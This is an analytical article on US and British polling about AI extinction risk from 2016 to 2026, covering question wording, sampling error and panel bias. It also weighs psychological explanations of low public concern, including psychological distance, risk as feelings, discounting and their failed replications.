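# Public Perception of AI Catastrophic Risk: Distance, Sudden Shifts and the Comparison with Climate Change

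## What polls about AI catastrophe measure, and what they showed up to mid-2026

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes deaths, or a loss of human control, on a very large scale, up to human extinction. The term overlaps with "existential risk", which *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) defines as a threat of premature extinction for intelligent life that began on Earth, or of permanent, drastic damage to its potential. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed two hundred million people and left the rest to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. The longest-running polls cover extinction, and there is much less evidence about how people see disasters that stop short of it.

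Pollsters have asked Americans different questions about AI and human extinction, so their differing results do not contradict one another. The share who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by the end of 2024, then returned to 45% by April 2026. When another organisation asked Americans an open-ended question about likely causes of extinction, the share who named AI rose from 7% to 34% in under four years, with no similar dip. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that around the start of June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

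### Concern, likelihood, salience and action

Concern is how worried a person says they are about an outcome when asked. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think it is. Salience is how readily the issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among the problems they care about. Willingness to act is readiness to do something about it, such as voting on the issue or making a sacrifice. A person can be high on some of these and low on others without being inconsistent. For example, a homeowner may think a fire very unlikely, say she is worried about it when a pollster asks, go months without thinking of it, and still pay for insurance every year.

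In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion surveys and found that 88% of the questions dealt with what people know or believe about AI, 7% with what they do and 4% with what they feel. They also warn against inferring one from another, since someone who supports a use of AI does not necessarily intend to use it, and someone who opposes it may never vote on that basis.

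There is little evidence on what moves people to act, and it is not encouraging for campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk came last in every demographic group. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimated majority support for it at all ages, but cautioned that people who endorse the statement may not endorse policies that would put it into practice. People can also support a particular safety rule while thinking the comparison with nuclear war is absurd.

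### How wording changes the answer

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), its poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that ran its own poll later that month, objected that respondents could be reporting how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can honestly answer "very concerned" because the end of the human race would be very bad.

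Rethink Priorities therefore asked about these things separately in a survey of 2,444 American adults. The survey took place in the same month as the YouGov poll that found 46%. It estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely". When people had to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Most people (72%) said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects on themselves or society.

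Part of the gap comes from the time limit in Rethink Priorities' question. YouGov ran a second poll in April 2023 that did ask about likelihood, with no time limit, and 44% called it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. Someone who expects that to happen only in the distant future would be counted in YouGov's 44% but not in Rethink Priorities' 9%. The answer scales also differ, and respondents may choose "somewhat likely" more readily than "moderately likely".

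YouGov designed that second poll to address complaints about the first. In the first, the question about extinction came after one on AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people gloomier. In the second, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence, moved the alarming quotation later, asked about eight other threats alongside AI, and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible (10% did). The total who were concerned was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. That is good evidence that the order of the questions did not cause the first result. It does not resolve Rethink Priorities' objection, because both versions used the same ambiguous phrase.

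The second poll also gives the clearest sign that concern about a catastrophe is different from its perceived likelihood. An act of God was considered a likely end for humanity by 62% of respondents, but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI, slightly more respondents were concerned (46%) than thought it likely (44%).

Near the start of the survey, before any specific threat had come up, only 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, yet 66% later said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Nuclear weapons are one possible cause, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. YouGov attributed the result to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed scenario more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Whatever the effect is called, naming a cause raises concern, so part of any such figure comes from the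 pollster having described the danger.

When YouGov asked Americans about "a technology" ending the human race, rather than AI specifically, 41% were concerned, close to the usual figure for AI. When it asked people in Britain in December 2025 about AI that could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 75% were concerned. The milder wording may partly explain the higher figure, since threatening humanity is much less severe than ending it and "could eventually" is much weaker than "will". But the polls also took place in different countries, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording.

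The largest drop comes when respondents have to choose between AI and other threats. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Only 16% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Seven weeks earlier, 43% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

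A question that names AI is a prompted question, while an unprompted one leaves people to name the dangers themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked about 1,450 British adults to name the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next hundred years. After weighting, it estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, roughly half the 17% who had picked it from a YouGov list a year before. The format alone should have made the 2024 figure higher, because nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have ticked about two boxes each. Climate change accordingly did far better in the open survey (58% against 38%). Rethink Priorities guessed that either the idea of AI causing extinction does not occur to people until somebody mentions it and then seems plausible, or it does occur to them and they leave it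 out for fear of looking silly.

### The record in Britain and America

YouGov has run the longest series, in Britain, where it has asked people since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or artificial intelligence was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. By mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement, YouGov (2023) found that it had risen to 17%. No other cause on the list gained over those fifteen months. But the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten over the same period.

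Support for precautions moved more than either. In 2016, 27% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots or AI. YouGov recorded 43% in early 2022, and the figure was 64% by mid-2023. It may be so high because wanting the government to have a plan commits respondents to very little.

Answers to the list question change quickly in response to news. YouGov (2022) interviewed 1,747 adults in late January, and 43% picked nuclear war. When YouGov repeated the question after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 61% did, while the results for every other cause were practically unchanged. That 18-point rise was larger than the one for AI in 2023.

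In YouGov's US polls, concern about extinction from AI fell and then recovered. The share of Americans who were concerned was 43% in November 2023, 39% in March 2024 (YouGov, 2024) and 36% at the end of 2024 (YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs). In March 2025 it was 37%, which YouGov (2025) described as little changed, although the share who expected AI to harm society had risen from 34% to 40% over the same three months. In June 2025, 43% were concerned about extinction and 47% expected harm to society (YouGov, 2025). In the last reading before summer 2026, taken around the start of April, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov's *AI*, 2026).

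The unprompted American series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants the public to know more about such risks. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a hundred years, from most to least probable. An answer with "AI", "robots" or "computers" in it counts as a mention of AI; "technology" does not. In August 2026 the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) brought the series up to date. Side by side, the two American records look like this:

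| Date | Concerned about AI ending the human race, when asked (YouGov) | Name AI among three causes of extinction, unprompted (Existential Risk Observatory) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| March–April 2024 | 39% | 15% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | |
| December 2025 | | 24% |
| April 2026 | 45% | |
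| August 2026 | | 34% |

### Is a rise of six points a rise?

The rise from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 is larger than chance would usually produce. Two samples from a population that has not changed its mind will still differ by chance, and the standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This is 1.43 percentage points for the March poll, which had 1,132 respondents, and 1.48 for the June poll, which had 1,112. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.06 points, so the six-point rise is 2.9 standard errors. If opinion had not changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about one in 270 pairs of polls.

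That calculation understates the margin of error because it assumes a simple random sample. YouGov instead interviews members of its panel and weights their answers, counting some for more than one person and others for a fraction of one, until the mix of ages, education, past votes and so on matches that of adult citizens. For the March 2025 poll, the methodology note to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives weights between 0.05 and 6.06, so one respondent could count for more than a hundred times as much as another. Uneven weights make the results less precise. A standard approximation of the equivalent simple random sample, for weights that average one, divides the sample size by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation. Here the standard deviation was 0.921, so the 1,132 interviews are divided by 1.85, which gives about 612. That smaller effective sample raises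 the margin of error from 2.9 points to 4.0, the figure YouGov states.

A margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so a margin of 4 points means a standard error of 2.04 points for each poll and 2.89 for the difference between the two. The six-point rise is therefore 2.1 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one in 27 pairs of polls. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so the unrounded gap between the samples could have been anywhere from five to seven points, or 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors. The rise was probably real, but those two polls are too weak a basis for a theory.

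The evidence for the longer swings is stronger. Concern fell by ten points from April 2023 to the end of 2024, reaching 36%. The first poll had a very large sample, so if the second had the usual 4-point margin of error, the fall is nearly five standard errors. The recovery to 45% by April 2026 is a little over three. Concern therefore fell and then recovered, though the polls are too coarse to show when it began to rise again.

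The share of respondents who were not sure how concerned they were rose from 13% in April 2023 to 18% in April 2026. Excluding them changes the trend slightly. Among those who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026, so the fall had fully reversed.

The observatory's samples are much smaller, at about 300 people each. By a similar calculation, the rise from 12% to 15% between April 2023 and April 2024 is barely one standard error and could easily be chance. The later rises to 24% and then to 34% are each around 2.7 standard errors, and the whole rise from 7% is far larger than chance could explain.

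### Who is on the panel

A margin of error covers only random sampling error. YouGov's panel is opt-in, meaning that people sign up to take surveys. Weighting can correct for having too few pensioners or too many graduates, but not for traits the pollster hasn't measured. If people who join online panels see technology differently from others of the same age, education and vote, a larger sample won't remove the bias.

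For a probability panel, the pollster invites households chosen at random instead of letting people volunteer. Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its panel from a random sample of US home addresses, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection, and interviews people by telephone as well as online. Probability sampling is slow and expensive, and uncommon in research on AI. Of the surveys whose sampling method Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match them to the population.

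Opt-in panels measure trends more reliably than levels, as long as their bias stays constant. The best series based on probability samples moves in the same direction on the broader question of concern about AI. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. But Pew's question wasn't about extinction, and unease about AI in daily life can grow without fear of extinction growing, as seems to have happened in YouGov's polls in the winter of 2024–25. Our World in Data, a research publisher, notes that long-run comparable data on opinion about AI is rare. For catastrophic risk in particular, there is little beyond the series described here.

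The observatory recruits respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. It accepts adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English, and it describes no weighting. Rethink Priorities also used Prolific for its 2023 poll, but it then modelled how answers varied with age, education, income, party and other traits, and used the model to predict the answers of the actual population. It also checked whether an "overly online" sample had exaggerated the fear of AI. If anything, people who seldom used the internet were more concerned than others.

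### Answers made up on the spot

Most people have had little reason to form a view on AI catastrophe, a problem that even a perfect sample would not solve. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 40% of Americans said they had little or no understanding of the issues surrounding AI. Dreksler and colleagues note that many surveys assume familiarity with AI instead of measuring it. Rethink Priorities warned that its own questions might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers people give because they were asked, without a settled attitude behind them.

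Many people seem to find whatever scenario a pollster describes fairly likely. In March 2025, 60% of Americans told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. In October 2025, 61% told YouGov that AI was likely to keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (Android Central, 2025). Opinion is unlikely to have reversed that much in seven months, especially during a year of rapid progress in AI. Most respondents to the October poll also thought AI would destroy humanity one day. An AI less intelligent than people could conceivably do that, but probably few respondents had such an AI in mind.

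Numerical estimates are similarly loose, since they depend heavily on which summary is reported. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

People who come up with an answer on the spot draw on whatever comes to mind, such as the previous question, a film, or last week's news. Their answers can therefore change a lot for minor reasons. These changes still show what recent news has brought to mind, but a single poll is a poor measure of how firmly people hold a view.

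### Why prompted concern and unprompted mentions can part

Between April 2023 and the end of 2024, prompted concern fell while unprompted mentions rose slightly. Given the size of the observatory's samples, that rise may be noise, but mentions did not fall along with concern. The divergence is clear over the longer period from April 2023 to December 2025, when unprompted mentions doubled from 12% to 24% and prompted concern ended up about where it had started.

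One explanation is that the open question measures recall. To name AI, respondents must have connected it with extinction before the survey, and each year of news coverage makes that connection more familiar, even to people it does not frighten. When a survey asks about AI directly, people can say they are concerned without having thought about it before. Many of those who were "somewhat concerned" in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, may have been hearing the idea for the first time. A year of using chatbots could then have calmed them while others were learning the argument for worry. That would reduce the number of people who say they are concerned and increase the number who name AI unprompted. No published survey has followed the same people through those years, so this remains a conjecture.

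Embarrassment could produce the same pattern. If some people in 2022 feared AI but left it off the list to avoid looking foolish, mentions would rise as the subject became respectable, even if nobody's fear had changed. Rethink Priorities looked for self-censorship in 2023 by asking people to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. People may find it easier to attribute an awkward belief to others than to admit it, but they may also just be bad at guessing, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

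AI also gains when another cause fades, because respondents have three slots to fill and more of them then have room to name it. Rethink Priorities suspected a similar effect in Britain, where voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI and much less likely to name climate change, which left them a spare slot. Fear of nuclear war had spiked in 2022 and could have freed slots in the same way as it eased, but the observatory has published only its AI counts, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

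Finally, the two series sample different people. The observatory's respondents take surveys for money on a website, and a rise among them may outpace any rise among the general public. The observatory says that some participants do not take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict themselves, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 wave for the observatory, said the same about the 24% and emphasised the trend.

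With that caveat, the gap between prompted and unprompted concern has narrowed considerably. In April 2023, nearly four Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race for every one who named it unprompted. Based on the two 2026 readings, the ratio is about four to three. For most of this period, then, most of the people who told pollsters they were concerned would not have raised it themselves.

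## How distance and abstraction weaken the response to a threat

Many people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity but rarely think about it otherwise. A common explanation is that the danger feels remote, and that people respond weakly to remote dangers even when they believe in them. Psychologists call this sense of remoteness psychological distance. They have several theories of how it works, some with much better evidence than others.

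### Four kinds of distance

The social psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the best-known account, construal level theory. A construal is how a person represents something in their mind. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), they write that people directly experience only the here and now. An event can be distant from the here and now in four ways: it can lie in the future or past (time), happen somewhere else (space), happen to other people (social distance), or be unlikely or imaginary (hypotheticality).

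Construal level theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. Abstraction keeps the main features of something and drops the incidental ones, so "playing ball" becomes "having fun", with no mention of the ball. Trope and Liberman argue that this is useful because abstract features are less likely to change as an event approaches. Someone who wants to contact a friend next month can expect to still have that goal, but can't be sure of having an internet connection that day. Trope and Liberman think this becomes a habit, so people think abstractly about distant events even when they already know the details.

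They also hold that the four distances are linked. In one experiment they describe, people looked at landscape photographs with an arrow pointing to a near or distant spot. Each arrow had a word on it, such as "tomorrow" or "year", "we" or "others", "sure" or "maybe". People responded faster when the word matched the spot, for example when "others" or "maybe" was on an arrow pointing to a distant spot. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*, had already treated low probability as a form of distance, and reported that people grouped objects into broader categories when they thought an event was unlikely.

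The theory predicts that distance makes people give more weight to the central features of a thing and less to the details, rather than simply dulling their feelings. When people imagined buying a radio in a year's time instead of the next day, they were more satisfied with one that had good sound and a useless clock, and less satisfied with one that had poor sound and a useful clock. In other experiments, people were asked to argue for and against a new policy, such as restricting private cars in a city centre. They came up with more advantages and fewer drawbacks when the policy was further off.

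The theory doesn't clearly predict low concern about AI catastrophe, because even people who think about extinction abstractly should still recognize its central feature, that everyone dies. The theory fits better with the broad support in Britain for government contingency plans against AI, since people considering a plan from a distance should give more weight to its aim than to its cost and inconvenience. However, they may support such plans simply because it is easy to agree, which would explain the result just as well.

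Trope and Liberman distinguish how much people value an outcome from how motivated they are to act on it now. A student who neglects an exam that is months away can catch up later, so they have less reason to study today, even if passing matters just as much. Similarly, someone could think extinction would be terrible and still assume there is plenty of time for somebody to prevent it.

### Failed replications

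Hundreds of published experiments support construal level theory, but large attempts to repeat them have mostly failed. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest attempt, which involved 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. It repeated two classic experiments, on distance in time and space, and adapted the same design to social distance and likelihood. Participants imagined near or distant situations and then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions. For example, locking a door could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house".

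The effect size here, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive value means that the distant situation produced more abstract choices, as the theory predicts. The last column shows how strongly people felt the difference in distance itself.

| Kind of distance | Effect in the original experiment | Effect found by Calderon and colleagues (95% interval) | Difference in felt distance |
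|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.98 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 1.22 |
| Social | no direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 1.98 |

Only time had an effect that was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and that effect was tiny. On a 19-item test, people who imagined the distant future chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions, compared with 9.09 for the near future. The result for social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions sounded more flattering and people preferred to flatter those close to them. This reversal disappeared when Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how positive each description sounded.

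Earlier experiments were far too small to detect effects of this size. Half had 70 participants or fewer, whereas Calderon and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 4,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of time. Small studies that do find an effect usually overestimate it, and if journals prefer positive results, the published record will exaggerate the effect. Maier and colleagues corrected for this in a 2024 reanalysis of the earlier literature and estimated an average effect near zero.

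Other replications have had similar results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Across four experiments, *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found that distance in time had no systematic effect on how harshly people judged wrongdoing, contrary to one of the theory's better-known results.

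*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, criticizes the multi-laboratory study for inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of time. The commentary argues that the checks on felt distance did not test the actual manipulations, and participants did rate distances used in an experiment they had not taken part in. But inattention is unlikely to explain the result, because excluding the roughly 17% of participants who failed a comprehension question hardly changed the estimates. The effect of time may be real under good conditions, but it is probably much smaller than the original studies suggested.

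Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract. They did not test whether people care less about distant harms, which could be true for other reasons. So the failures cast doubt on abstraction as the mechanism and on any explanation of public indifference to AI that relies on it.

### Risk as a feeling

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) proposed a mechanism that doesn't depend on abstraction in *Risk as Feelings*. Most theories of decision assume that people judge how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is, then combine the two. The paper argued that people also have immediate feelings about a risk, such as dread, and that these often override their considered judgement when the two conflict. Feelings depend heavily on how vividly people can picture the outcome, whether they have experienced anything like it and how soon it is due, and much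 less on its probability.

In one group of experiments, participants sat through a countdown to a possible electric shock. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose with the strength of the shock they expected, but the stated chance of receiving it made no difference unless it was zero. Rottenstreich and Hsee found something similar when they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a harm. People would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a brief, painful shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

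Vividness also changes what people will pay. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people offered more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause, which includes terrorism. Flood insurance, by contrast, is hard to sell even when heavily subsidised. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance, even after researchers account for how likely people think another disaster is.

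This theory more easily explains how someone could believe AI will probably destroy humanity yet give it little thought. Nobody has lived through such a catastrophe or knows anyone who has. Films provide plenty of images, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that killer robots and charismatic heroes make AI takeover seem like something from a superhero story. Vivid images of the danger can therefore give people a reason not to take it seriously.

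The theory also implies that even a small chance of an outcome can frighten people once they have a vivid and believable picture of it. Concern could then rise quickly without much change in perceived likelihood.

Most of this evidence comes from studies of brief personal harms such as shocks and small losses, so applying it to human extinction is an extrapolation. It also concerns the gap between belief and feeling, so it can't account for people who don't believe in the danger, such as the many who told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that extinction from AI was "not at all likely".

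### What delay does to a future loss

People also give less weight to an outcome the longer they have to wait for it, which economists and psychologists call discounting. A common model, hyperbolic discounting, uses the formula V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the weight the outcome has now, A is the size of the gain or loss, D is the delay, and k is how steeply the person discounts.

Suppose a loss has a size of 100 and k is 0.25 per year. Twenty years before the loss, its present weight is 100/(1 + 0.25 × 20), or about 17. The weight is 29 at ten years, 44 at five, 67 at two and 80 at one. It therefore rises by 12 points in the first ten years and by 33 in the last two. Under exponential discounting, the weight would rise by the same percentage every year. Here it rises by about 4% in the first year and 25% in the last, so a threat can seem minor for a long time and then suddenly urgent.

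Hyperbolic discounting can also make people change their minds about a precaution. Imagine that a measure costing 60 can prevent a loss of 100, but must be in place five years before the loss would occur. Ten years before the bill is due, the cost has a present weight of 17 and the loss, then fifteen years away, a weight of 21, so the precaution looks worthwhile. When the bill arrives, the cost weighs the full 60 and the loss, still five years off, only 44. Someone who sincerely supported the measure will now reject it, although they have learned nothing new about the cost or the danger. Exponential discounting would not produce this reversal, because the weights of the cost and the loss would grow at the same rate.

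These numbers are only illustrative. Researchers usually estimate k from choices about money, and it varies greatly from person to person. People also tend to discount losses less steeply than gains, and large amounts less steeply than small ones, so they may discount a future catastrophe less than in the example.

The formula also leaves out doubt about whether the loss will happen. The simplest way to include it is to multiply the result by the perceived probability. The loss then has more weight twenty years in advance for someone who puts the chance at 50% (a weight of 8) than on the eve of the event for someone who puts it at 5% (a weight of 5). For a disputed danger such as AI catastrophe, how likely people think it is could therefore matter more than how soon it would happen.

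### A danger that is near and far at once

AI is close in time, since many people already use it every day and leaders of AI companies have predicted systems that match human abilities within a few years. It is also socially close, because people's friends, colleagues and children use it. But the harm remains hypothetical, as no AI has caused a catastrophe on the scale in question. Daily experience of a helpful chatbot may even make the harm harder to imagine.

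The public doesn't necessarily see advanced AI as distant. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an analysis of polling in the United States, found that Americans expected it sooner than prediction markets and recent expert surveys suggested. People in Sweden were more doubtful that it would come at all. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 people there about six possible developments. Of these respondents, 83% expected major medical breakthroughs from AI, 41% expected mass unemployment, and only 28% expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

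Of the six, Swedes were least likely to expect general intelligence, even though the list included uncontrollable superintelligent AI. At least as many therefore expected an AI far beyond human abilities as expected one that only matched them. This looks like the problem in YouGov's polls, where respondents found whatever scenario the pollster described fairly plausible. It also suggests that many people don't think of AI development as a series of stages, each leading to the next.

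Distance in time may not be the main reason people don't worry more about powerful AI. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 study in which Anil Menon and a co-author, Zhang, randomly divided survey respondents into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. The people given the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed than those given the distant one. Menon concluded that "Americans' beliefs about automation risks are stubborn", and he and Zhang argued that the result challenges the assumption that making a technological threat feel more immediate will increase support for regulation or safety nets.

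That result is striking because the dates were so far apart. With the formula and rate used above, a loss two years away has nearly seven times the present weight of one 36 years away. One possible reason for the lack of effect is that respondents did not believe a date they read once in a survey. Another is that those who already expected AI soon learned nothing from hearing 2026. Job loss, unlike extinction, has many precedents, so the result applies to catastrophic risk only by analogy.

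The polls also give reason to doubt that time is the main obstacle. Predicted dates for powerful AI came closer every month, yet Americans' concern about extinction from AI fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* suggested that policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation if people think advanced AI will arrive within five years. That may still be right, but Menon and Zhang's experiment doesn't support it.

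### Growth, death and personal reference

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes three further reasons why warnings about extinction fail to move people: they underestimate exponential growth, avoid thinking about death, and respond weakly to things they can't relate to themselves. Each reason draws on older research that wasn't about AI.

The research on growth is the most solid. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend rapidly growing number series and graphs by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. Errors of that size are easy to make. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 16 after four years and 1,024 after ten. Someone who sees in year four that it grew by 8 in the last year, and assumes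 it will keep adding 8 a year, will predict 64 for year ten, about 6% of the true figure.

Correcting the error can affect support for policy. In experiments in the United States in March 2020, Lammers and colleagues found that people underestimated how fast coronavirus cases were growing, and that people who were helped to avoid this mistake supported social distancing more. This finding may not carry over to AI. Infections grew exponentially for a time, and each was a harm in itself. AI systems' abilities may also grow exponentially, but how those abilities translate into danger is disputed. Growth bias should also lead the public to expect advanced AI later than specialists do, but the AIMS survey found that Americans expected it sooner.

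The claim about death relies on terror management theory, according to which awareness of death can make people anxious, and they limit this anxiety by defending their self-esteem and their view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else, and then everyone judges people who support or attack their values. Burke and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 277 such experiments found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35.

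Many Labs 4, a replication project led by Richard Klein, then repeated one of the classic experiments on a much larger scale. In the original, published in 1994, American students who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the author of a pro-American essay over the author of an anti-American one. The replication, with 1,550 participants after exclusions at 17 laboratories, did not reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. The average effect size (*d*) was about 0.03 in the first release of the results, compared with above 1 in the original.

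Chatard and colleagues, who defend the theory, objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the project's plan required. They reported that the effect appeared among laboratories that had recruited enough people and followed the original researchers' advice. Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the data under many rules for excluding participants and laboratories, and found that the evidence generally favoured no effect. One failed replication can't refute hundreds of experiments, but if journals published mainly the successes, as they seem to have done for construal level theory, the average effect from the 277 experiments will be too high.

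Even if the effect is real, it only weakly supports the claim about AI, because the classic experiments measured how harshly people treat those who offend their values, not whether they avoid information about a danger. Health research provides more direct evidence of avoidance. In a 1966 study reviewed by Loewenstein and colleagues, visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer designed to produce different levels of fear. Those who saw the most frightening version were less willing to learn about their own health from an X-ray, but they cut down more on smoking.

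People also readily tell pollsters that they fear extinction from nuclear war, which would kill them just as surely as extinction from AI. If the thought of death were enough to make people shut out a warning, few would admit to that fear.

The idea about personal reference comes from research on memory. In 1977 Rogers and colleagues showed people a list of adjectives and found that they later remembered more of the ones they had considered as descriptions of themselves. Twenty years later, Symons and Johnson's meta-analysis of 129 studies found that relating a word to oneself improved memory by about 0.65 standard deviations compared with thinking about its meaning, and by about 0.35 compared with applying it to someone else. The finding is well supported, but remembering a word is very different from worrying about a catastrophe.

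The research on disaster insurance is more relevant because it connects personal experience with precautions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* applies a similar idea to *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that it credits with moving public opinion. Like an AI catastrophe, nuclear war on that scale had never happened, but people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. The lack of comparable images or memories for AI is a plausible reason for the difference in public response, though a single comparison is weak evidence.

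All three proposals describe stable habits of mind, which may have kept concern low to begin with but can't explain why it rose. Unprompted mentions of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose steeply between December 2022 and August 2026, yet people did not become better at judging exponential growth or less afraid of death during that time.

### Was low concern reasonable?

All these explanations assume that people should have been more worried. Low concern may instead have been a sensible response to weak or disputed evidence. Before anyone had seen an AI do anything catastrophic, the case for worry rested on forecasts and theoretical arguments, which some well-informed people rejected. An ordinary person had little way of judging who was right.

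In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that expert guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts.

For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about how quickly its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Looking at present-day systems can't settle either question. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, so their near-even split is weak evidence of expert opinion as a whole, but this is the kind of debate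 the public hears.

Disputed evidence justifies a low estimate of the probability better than it justifies a lack of concern, because even a modest chance of losing everything is serious. The usual reply is that the same argument applies to any number of speculative disasters, and people can't worry about them all.

If people had been waiting for better evidence, their concern should have risen as the evidence improved. Much of the record from 2025 onwards fits this. The fall in concern in 2023 and 2024 is harder to explain this way, because AI systems were improving throughout. People might have been reassured that chatbots had arrived and nothing terrible had happened, but this was weak evidence against the experts who warned of extinction, because they were mostly worried about more powerful systems that did not yet exist.

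## Why widespread worry stays low on the list of priorities

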